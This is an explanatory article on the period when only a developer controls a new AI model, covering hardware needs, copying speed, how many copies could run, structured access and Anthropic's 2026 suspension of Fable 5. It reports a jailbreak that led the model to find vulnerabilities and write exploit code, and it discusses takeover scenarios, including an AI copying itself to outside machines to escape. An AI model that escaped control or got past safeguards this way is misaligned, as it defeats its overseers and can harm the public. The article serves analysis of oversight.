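# The period when only its developer controls a new AI system, and why it matters for oversight

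## From one file of weights to many running copies

The period of sole control is the time when only the organisation that developed a new AI system can use it. It begins with the first usable version and ends when someone outside the developer can use or hold the system independently. Until then, the developer alone decides whether the system runs, on what work and for whom, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field on which experts from more than 30 countries advised, lists among the gaps in public knowledge the systems that AI companies run internally and that nobody outside uses or understands. How much the period matters for oversight depends partly on what a model physically needs to run and how fast one copy can become thousands.

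### What training produces

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a neural network made up of many layers of simple processing units, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. During training, the network predicts pieces of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is wrong. The result is a file of weights, which number in the trillions in the largest models.

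Pre-training is the first stage and uses the most computing power. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do many similar calculations at once). A run with far fewer chips can still produce a large model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a pre-training budget of about 70 days on 512 NVIDIA B200 chips for a 688-billion-parameter model that is part of the South Korean government's sovereign AI project. During post-training, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts.

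During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved file is called a checkpoint. There is no exact point at which a checkpoint becomes a usable system. *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, mentions that late in development an early version of K3 was already doing most of the team's kernel optimisation (tuning the low-level programs that run on GPUs).

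Reinforcement learning also requires a developer to run many copies of a model before its training is finished. Some machines run copies that attempt tasks. Others compute new weights and send them to these copies. Miles, a program for this kind of training, sends new weights after every training step by default (*Miles v0.1*, 2026).

The file does nothing by itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on how developers might share AI safely, points out that weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool when run on the right computer. A developer can therefore let outsiders use the tool over the internet while keeping the information to itself. Shevlane compares this to issuing a keycard for certain rooms of a building. The developer can later revoke this access, which it could not do if it had handed over the file.

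A running copy is one instance of the model loaded on hardware and doing work. Many running copies can share one loaded set of weights, each with its own task and its own record of that task so far. A developer may therefore have far more running copies than sets of machines.

### From checkpoint to public release

Several stages lie between a checkpoint and the public. Developers skip some of them, and overlap or repeat others.

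| Stage | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in training | The training team | Developer | Yes |
| Internal deployment | Staff and automated systems inside the company | Developer | Yes |
| Limited release | Chosen outside organisations | Usually the developer alone | Yes, if it kept the weights |
| Public release as a service | Anyone who accepts the terms | Developer | Yes |
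| Public release of open weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone | No |

Kimi K3 went through most of these quickly. After the internal work on kernels, Moonshot AI opened the model to the public as a service on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It published the weights on 27 July. In between, engineers who maintain vLLM, an open-source program for running models, were preparing their software for K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support on the day the weights came out, along with a small companion model that makes K3 faster. Training the companion model requires K3's internal states, so some outsiders probably had the weights, or something close to them, before they were published.

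Most of the leading American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, do not go beyond the service stage. The developer keeps the weights, and every copy runs on machines that the developer owns, rents or has approved.

### Why a frontier model seldom fits on one server

To produce text at a useful speed, accelerators must keep the weights in their own fast memory. A typical AI server holds eight accelerators. The H100, NVIDIA's standard AI chip for several years, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes.

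A model's file size is its number of parameters times the space each one takes. At two bytes each, a common format, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot instead trained K3 to work with weights of about half a byte, which would give 1.4 terabytes if every parameter took exactly half a byte. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the published files at 1.56 terabytes. That is nearly two and a half H100 servers' worth of memory, not counting the additional memory needed to process text.

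K3's design reduces the calculation needed to run it, but not the memory. It is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them at a time. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 work on any one token (a word or piece of a word), so about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters are active at each step. All 896 experts must stay in memory because the next token may need a different 16.

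The size of the file therefore determines the minimum hardware for a replica, which is one complete set of weights loaded and ready to work. According to vLLM, K3 barely fits on a single DGX B300, a server with eight newer chips that have more memory, and needs at least 16 chips of the preceding B200 generation. Eight B200s, at 192 gigabytes each, hold 1,536 gigabytes, slightly less than the 1,560-gigabyte file. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*, a page of deployment settings, lists one replica at 16 GB200s or 32 of the older H200s. Thirty-two H200s have about 4.5 terabytes of memory, nearly three times what the weights occupy, which leaves room for the records that running copies keep of their own tasks. Moonshot AI itself recommends at least 64 accelerators, saying that large groups of closely connected chips serve the model more efficiently.

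*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies across the industry are making the same shift, from deploying a large model on a server to deploying it on a rack, a cabinet of servers connected closely enough to act as one machine. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 chips this way, and Google's largest pods connect up to 9,216.

Someone who obtained the file of such a model could do little with it on a desktop computer, but the hardware requirement is small for a developer. Each replica of K3 needs 16 B200s, so the 512 chips in A.X K2's training budget could hold 32 replicas, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips could hold more than 6,000.

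### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the network speed. A 2-terabyte file, somewhat larger than K3, is 16,000 gigabits, since a byte is eight bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second would copy it in 160 seconds.

Data centres already have faster links than that. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 400 gigabits a second for the network cards now in use, which cuts the time to 40 seconds. The same file would take almost four and a half hours over a one-gigabit office line. If every site that has the file passes it on to one that lacks it, the number of copies doubles every 160 seconds at the slower data-centre speed, and ten doublings turn one copy into 1,024 in about 27 minutes.

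Measured transfers often take longer than dividing file size by network speed would suggest, mostly because of work outside the network. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a training system for one of the Qwen models that sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to six groups of chips after each step. Sending the bytes alone would take 0.7 seconds per receiving machine. The full update took 15 to 18 seconds, because the system also had to gather the weights from the chips that held pieces of them, convert them and load them at the other end. For Kimi K2, K3's trillion-parameter predecessor, *Miles v0.1* reports that an ordinary broadcast takes almost a minute. Better engineering removes most of this delay. Licker and colleagues had each training chip write directly into the memory of the chips that needed the weights, and updated trillion-parameter models in 1.3 seconds.

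Loading a model has similar overheads. Zhu and colleagues timed standard software loading the 805-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4-Pro file onto one server's accelerators. This took 45 to 67 seconds even with the file already in the server's ordinary memory, because the software moved tens of thousands of pieces one after another. When they stored the weights as one continuous block and passed it down a chain of machines in the same rack, they loaded as many as eight new replicas in about a third of a second.

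Specialists got those results on some of the best hardware available. Hyperstack (2026), a cloud vendor, recorded a more ordinary case on 28 July 2026, the day after K3's weights came out. The model was answering requests on 32 H100s eleven minutes after the serving software started.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

Extra copies are useless without chips to run them on, but a developer that has just finished training a model already has the chips it used for training. How many copies could those chips run at once?

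*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual approximations for the computing a model needs. Passing one token through a model with N active parameters, called a forward pass, takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so the computing used for training could generate about 6ND/2N = 3D tokens, three times as many as the training data contained.

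Suppose, for illustration, that N is 200 billion, D is 30 trillion, the training run lasts 90 days, and each running copy produces 50 tokens a second. These numbers don't describe any particular model.

- Training takes 6 × 200 billion × 30 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The same computing could generate 3 × 30 trillion = 90 trillion tokens.
- Spread over another 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, that is about 11.6 million tokens a second.
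- At 50 tokens a second each, the chips could support about 230,000 copies at once, day and night.

The maximum number of copies doesn't depend on N, because a bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. It depends on the amount of training data, the length of the training run and the speed of each copy. If the developer had trained on the same data in 45 days with twice as many chips, those chips could run twice as many copies. Fifty tokens a second is a moderate speed. In vLLM's tests on 16 GB300 chips, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user, and 370 with the companion model, which drafts several tokens ahead for K3 to check in one pass.

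Real serving falls well below the ceiling. Training processes huge batches of text in parallel, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. Generation produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every token. Zhu and colleagues list the memory speed of a GB300 chip as 8 terabytes a second. At half a byte per weight, the chip can fetch 16 trillion weights a second. That is enough for 32 trillion operations a second for one copy, which is less than a hundredth of what the chip's arithmetic units can do. Operators recover much of the loss by running many copies from one replica, so that each fetched weight is used for all of them.

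Memory then limits how many copies can share the chips. Each copy needs space for the record of its own task, and on 32 H100s K3's weights leave only about 1 of the 2.56 terabytes for these records and everything else. According to vLLM, operators can split each layer across the chips, which gives every user quick answers but leaves little room for records, so total output is low. They can instead spread the experts over many chips, which can raise total output, but traffic between the chips may slow each user's answers.

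The arithmetic is also less reliable for long tasks, because the figure of 2N leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this work as minor as long as the text is shorter than about twelve times the model's width. For a conventional model as wide as K3 (7,168 units), that limit would be about 86,000 tokens. K3 accepts a million, though three quarters of its layers use a mechanism that needs less computation to look back.

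The 90 trillion tokens have to cover reading as well as writing. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task with tools, uses a large share of its tokens to read files, web pages and the results of its own commands. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, an estimate of how many tokens per second the world's existing chips could produce, models reading and writing separately. The amount of useful work per token also varies. Bengio and colleagues point out that systems that reason at length before answering need more computing for each answer, so the same 230,000 copies would finish fewer tasks if each reasoned for longer.

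Finally, the developer also needs its chips for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the largest developers' computing among research, training and inference (running trained models). A developer that filled its whole training cluster with copies of its newest model would have to delay training the next one. Suppose that it spares a quarter of the cluster for copies, and that generating text gets a fifth as much useful work out of the chips as training did. Both fractions are guesses. The number of copies would then drop from 230,000 to about 11,500, which is still comparable to the workforce of a large company, and the copies could run day and night, including weekends.

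### Karnofsky's estimate and its successors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky started from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might require, and assumed a system that takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever created the first such system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

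Karnofsky's figure is more than 5,000 times the one worked out above, where 230,000 copies running for 90 days come to about 57,000 years of running time. The whole difference comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky's is nearly 28,000 times larger than 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though his system also needs five times as much computation per second to run. He was considering a system built around 2036, and he warns in a footnote that Cotra's report was an exercise in setting bounds, not a literal prediction of one enormous run. His estimate also doesn't account for memory or idle arithmetic units. If no developer ever carries out a 10³⁰-operation run, the estimate of hundreds of millions of copies won't apply, but the reasoning holds for smaller runs. Training takes so much more computation than running a copy that a developer with enough computing power to train a system can also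 run a great many copies of it.

Karnofsky used the estimate to argue that AI systems with only human-level ability could overpower humanity by force of numbers. His argument also requires the copies to work together against people, which he openly assumes for the sake of argument. The estimate of how many copies could run does not depend on that assumption.

More recent estimates fall between the two figures. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's head, Amodei, says that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which matches the cluster sizes he expects by about 2027. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates about 7 million digital workers by comparing the tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 could process in a day with the number that a person effectively gets through by reading, thinking and writing. It counts only tasks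 that the models can already do. A "digital worker" is a day's worth of human output, which may take several running copies or a fraction of one, so the 7 million and the 230,000 measure different things.

Copying is not an obstacle in any of these estimates, and the measured times support that. A developer with idle chips can go from one replica to hundreds within an hour. The supply of chips and the developer's decision about how to use them limit the number of replicas, and the same goes for spread beyond the developer. On 27 July 2026, the day K3's weights came out, Willison noted that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, was already offering K3 from seven providers. Moonshot's licence requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to models and belongs to a group with revenue above 20 million dollars a year, but Moonshot had no physical means of stopping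 anyone who had downloaded the file and had 16 B200s available from running K3.

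## What it means for a developer to have sole control

Moonshot AI lost sole control of K3 when it published the model file, regardless of how many machines were running the model at the time. Early writers on powerful AI seldom had to distinguish the file from the machines, because they pictured one AI on one computer, controlled by one small team. Some people still defend this picture. It is accurate about how few people control a new system at first, but wrong to assume that the system runs on a single computer.

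### The AI in the basement

The best-known version appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. His case was strongest for an AI that improved too fast for a second project to come close in time.

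In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group led by Katja Grace (2014) discussed how large a lead a team would need to outcompete the rest of the world. One figure under discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. A participant thought this too demanding, since a team that captured the right small part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, would not need the rest. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. He said that a team 1,000 times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that others would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm take theirs.

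*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts and the transcript of a 2011 live debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been arguing about the same question since 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to build better ones, and emerges only when it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team used its own tools to improve its own work, as UberTool would, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding without having displaced anyone. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project working alone lacks that help, so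 it needs some other huge advantage to compensate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a single research project to build the first AI to cross a threshold of intelligence, much as the ancestors of humans once did, while everyone else still worked with unimproved human brains. When an audience member asked whether the team, imagined as working in a basement, would release nothing until it could take over the world, Yudkowsky agreed.

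Hanson made one exception, for computer models of scanned human brains. Such a model would be useless until it was accurate enough to work as well as a person, so progress would come in a single jump. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once. Large language models become useful more gradually, as Moonshot's engineers found when they put an unfinished K3 to work, but a developer that has just trained one usually has enough chips to run thousands of copies.

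In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes revived the basement view after most AI safety researchers had dropped it. He believes that large language models are the wrong kind of system and that someone will find a learning method closer to the brain's. He guesses that a human-level AI of this type would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Getting from its first impressive result to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research and no more than two calendar years. He expects no public release in that time, and perhaps hardly any internal deployment. He argues that engineers could always do more good by improving the AI than by preparing it for use, and that the research would be cheap enough not to depend on revenue. Once the method became known, though, tens of thousands of groups could train their own AI.

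Much of this argument depends on Byrnes's estimate that one graphics card is enough. He doesn't defend the estimate in the essay, beyond tracing it to his views on what the brain computes. A company with 100,000 chips could also use any method that works on one card, and could run bigger models and far more copies. So a basement team would have to find the method first and keep it secret.

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Byrnes all took seriously the idea that one project might hold a powerful new system before anyone else did. Frontier models do begin as checkpoints that only the training team can load, but they are unlikely to run on a single machine, given the hardware that a model like K3 needs. Byrnes describes an AI that starts on one graphics card, but even he doesn't expect it to stay there. He compares the mature system to a million fast copies of a genius, and thinks the world will already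 have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs.

### Machines, holders and deciders

In the basement example, the AI runs on one machine, and one team both has the file and decides what the AI does. Anyone who found the machine would also find the people in control. Real systems differ from this example on all three points, so a definition of sole control has to say whether it depends on where the AI runs, who has the file, or who decides what the AI does.

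A developer has sole control of a system when it alone decides whether each copy runs, on what work and for whom. It can have sole control however many machines the system runs on. It loses sole control if another party has the weights and enough hardware to run them, because that party can then start a copy and decide how to use it.

"Can" here means physically able. A licence may forbid someone who has a copy of the model to run it, but a developer that relies on that person's promise has less control than one that never handed over a readable file.

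Many parties can stop a copy of the system but not start one. For example, the owner of a rented data centre can cut the power, and a court can issue an injunction. These vetoes limit what the developer can do, but they don't let anyone else use the system, so the developer can still have sole control.

A developer's sole control ends when an outsider holds or uses the system independently. Holding it independently means having weights that run without the developer's help. Using it independently means setting one's own tasks, without the developer having chosen the user and agreed on the purpose beforehand.

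### Cases that test the definition

A company that runs 11,500 copies of an unreleased model on thousands of machines in several data centres has sole control of it if every copy starts and stops on the company's orders. It would have no more control if it ran a single copy in a locked room.

Whether a limited release ends sole control depends on its terms. If the developer picks each outside organisation, restricts what it may do and keeps the weights, then the developer still decides who the system runs for and on what work, so it keeps sole control. It loses sole control once a partner receives the weights or may use the system for anything it likes, even if the public has never heard of the model. If the engineers who prepared vLLM for K3 had its weights before Moonshot opened its public service, then sole control of K3 ended before the public could use it.

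The period of sole control is over once the system is a public service, because millions of people set their own tasks for it. But the developer is still the only holder of the weights, and it can ban a user, block a type of request or switch off the service. It therefore keeps a good deal of control after sole control ends. The two are easy to confuse because the developer of a basement AI would lose both at once.

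Cloud hosting makes it harder to tell how many parties control a system. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models both directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A developer keeps sole control if only its software can read the weights on the host's machines. If the host's staff could load the weights and run their own copy, the host would also have control, whatever the contract said. This depends on encryption and access rights, which customers of the service cannot see.

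In the simplest case, the developer publishes the weights and permanently loses sole control, because it cannot get the copies back. Theft has the same effect on a smaller scale, as long as the thief has the hardware to run the model. The definition depends on who can in fact run the system, so a developer whose weights have leaked no longer has sole control even if it hasn't noticed. A developer also loses sole control if the AI copies itself to outside machines, which is how Byrnes thinks a superintelligence may well escape, and there may then be no person or organization deciding what the copy does.

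The definition treats a company as one party, which can hide who inside it controls the system. Suppose that only a dozen people in a company of several thousand can start copies of the newest model and read the records of what the copies did. In practice those dozen people have sole control, even though on paper it belongs to the company. Grace touched on this difference when a member of the reading group argued that the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the world. Grace found that plausible for the country, but thought that any small group involved would have struggled to do it. A small group needs many others to cooperate before it can use a bomb for its own ends. With enough copies of a capable AI, it might need much less cooperation, because the copies could do work that it would otherwise have to persuade colleagues to do. It is therefore worth asking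 which people inside the developer can give an unreleased system work, and who else would know.

### Serving many users while keeping the weights

Shevlane uses the term "structured access" for the arrangement behind most commercial AI, in which outsiders use a model without receiving it. This arrangement requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Some are part of the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its language model making medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. The most basic of these are keeping the weights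 and training code private and guarding them against theft.

Shevlane compares this arrangement to laboratories that print DNA to order. The laboratory screens each order for sequences that could be used in a weapon, and the customer gets the DNA but not the printer. An early example in AI was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could access over the internet on OpenAI's conditions. Google offered a narrower face-recognition service, which recognized only a particular set of celebrities and was available only to customers Google had accepted.

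Shevlane concludes that a developer cannot divide up the information in a model so that it serves only good uses. Anyone who knows enough to run the model can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use the whole chatbot. A developer that offers its model as a service can restrict uses more precisely, because it can watch how people use the model and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

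One objection to structured access is that it leaves a great deal of power with the company that runs the service. Shevlane replies that the developer could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate those decisions. In June 2026 a government did intervene with hardly any notice.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity only.

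Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that a US official had confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. The firm called it the first known use of American export-control powers of this kind.

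Anthropic cut off everyone's access to the models, although the directive did not forbid Americans to use them, because the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

The directive cited national security authorities but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later attributed the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). The jailbreak led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

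Anthropic complied but objected. It called the jailbreak narrow, saying it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic argued that such a finding should not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

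Anthropic ran these tests and wrote this summary of the case against it, and it has an interest in the outcome. The government also had reasons for concern beyond the Amazon report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so only those safeguards keep these abilities from the public. Anthropic says nobody has found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of these abilities, but that someone probably will eventually. An official who learned of even a minor bypass three days after launch had some reason to worry about the next one. That argument supports a quick investigation more clearly than it supports a ban based on nationality, which would have left any American free to keep using the same jailbreak.

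On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations have Mythos 5 back, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. It did so after a Commerce Department review of the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also turns away more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the cloud companies.

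Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. OpenAI was affected too, facing a request to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

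The recall worked because Anthropic had kept the weights. No customer had a copy to run, so the company could withdraw the model worldwide by changing its own service. It could not withdraw what people had made with the model in three days of use. A similar order against K3 would have achieved little once others had the weights.

Fable 5 was closed to the public again for nineteen days. A period of sole control can therefore begin again after a public release, as long as the developer has not distributed the weights. This time, only some of the developer's staff could lawfully use the model, because the directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees but not their American colleagues.

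The government could veto use of the model, but nothing in the directive gave it the weights or let it run the model itself. This was much milder than the confiscation of assets that Christiano had expected outsiders to use against a dominant AI firm, but it showed how quickly a state can act against a developer within its jurisdiction. The department also needed to send only one letter, whereas it would have had no single party to address if fifty companies in twenty countries had held the weights.

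### Which control ends at which event

| Event | Exclusive use by the developer | Exclusive hold on the weights | Power to stop every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs more copies on its own machines | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Limited release as a service | Continues in part: the developer picks the users and their purposes | Continues | Continues |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | Depends on whom the host serves | Ends if the host can read the weights | Ends if the host can start copies by itself |
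| Public release as a service | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Government order to suspend the service | Returns if all outsiders lose access | Continues | Continues, but the developer needs permission to resume |
| Theft of the weights by someone with enough hardware | Ends | Ends | Ends, unless someone recovers or destroys every stolen copy |
| Publication of the weights | Ends | Ends | Ends for good |

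## How long sole control lasts, and why it is usually short

Developers usually end sole control themselves by releasing a model within a few months of finishing it. Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Exact lengths are harder to find because few companies publish the date their staff began using a model.

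### Dated cases

One of the longest and earliest documented waits was for GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a version less than a tenth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. Microsoft disclosed that day that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since it started opening to the public five weeks earlier.

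Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March the company had found that the model could hack at the level of a nation-state. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, but not to the public. The public got a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June.

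The records for later models are less detailed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release around 1 September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company, includes a chart of public and unreleased Anthropic models. Most of Anthropic's staff got access to the last unreleased one, Model 4, in late September. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, mentions an internal model that the public could not yet use.

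| System | Earliest dated point | Later events | Length, as far as the dates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Announcement, 14 February 2019 | Full weights, 5 November 2019 | Almost nine months |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Public use through Bing, from 7 February 2023; OpenAI's own launch, 14 March 2023 | Six or seven months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April; public release of Fable 5, 9 June | Six weeks to the limited release, fifteen to Fable 5 |
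| Kimi K3 | Unpublished | Public service, 16 July 2026; weights, 27 July | Unknown before the service opened; eleven days from service to weights |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside testing, at least ten business days before release | Release, about 1 September 2026 | At least two weeks |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | Use by most staff, late September 2026 | No known release by the end of October | At least a month |
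| Anthropic's internal model of December 2026 | 4 December or earlier | None yet | Unfinished |

The length of sole control depends on which event counts as its end. After about 30 days, outsiders learned that Mythos Preview existed, when Fortune reported on leaked draft material about it on 26 March and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. Anthropic announced it on day 42. Glasswing partners could use it from then on, but only on Anthropic's terms, so sole control continued. The public gained access to Fable 5 after 105 days, lost it three days later when the US government intervened, and regained it on day 127.

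Whether Fable 5 counts as the same system as Mythos Preview is debatable. Kaplan's post includes a chart of how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) concluded from the chart that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 came from the same pre-training run. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so if the commenter is right, Fable 5 is a later version of Mythos Preview, and 105 days is a reasonable answer. If only the original weights count, Mythos Preview never reached the public.

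The start of the period is uncertain too. METR's chart dates each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, but a small team may have been working with it for weeks before that, as Moonshot's engineers did with an early version of K3. The nine months listed for GPT-2 start at its announcement, when OpenAI had already trained it. Most of the lengths in the table are therefore minimums.

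### How a fixed lag can become a wider gap

The same delay leaves the public further behind when models improve faster. If progress is steady, the capability gap equals the delay multiplied by the rate of progress.

Suppose a company always releases a model two months after its staff start using it. If its best models gain 15 points a year on some index, the public is 2.5 points behind. If research speeds up to 30 points a year, the same delay leaves the public 5 points behind. The company could truthfully say it releases its models as promptly as ever, although the gap has doubled. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this to happen as AI takes over more of the research.

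The rates in the example are close to those Anthropic has measured. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's scores, cites the company's estimate that its models gained 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and 28.8 points a year afterwards. AP (2026) reported that METR's later estimate was also about twice the earlier pace. Five points is about nine weeks of progress at the newer rate, but almost four months at the older one.

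New models arrive one at a time, so the gap between what staff and the public can use changes in steps. It widens when staff get a new model and narrows when the public gets one.

### What the index measures

These points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the method looks for the values that best fit the known results. In its usual form, the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

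1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If C equals D, the model should get half the marks. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains, this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, so a model can have a score without having taken every test.

Anthropic calculates its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its data overlap little with Epoch's, so nobody can directly compare scores from the two versions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored about 153 on Anthropic's version and Mythos Preview about 161.

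### The gap between internal and public models

METR's chart uses Anthropic's version of the index to compare the company's public models with an early version of Mythos Preview and several internal models identified only by number. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used the chart to calculate the gap between the best internal model and the best public one for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when the public could not use Fable 5.

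The gap varied widely over those seven months. If the early version of Mythos Preview scored close to the finished model's 161, the gap began at about 8 points and stayed there for seven weeks, until Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April. Some later gaps were much smaller. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and beat them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. That is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay thinks each pair is two checkpoints of the same pre-trained model, in which case the staff had a slightly better version of what customers were getting.

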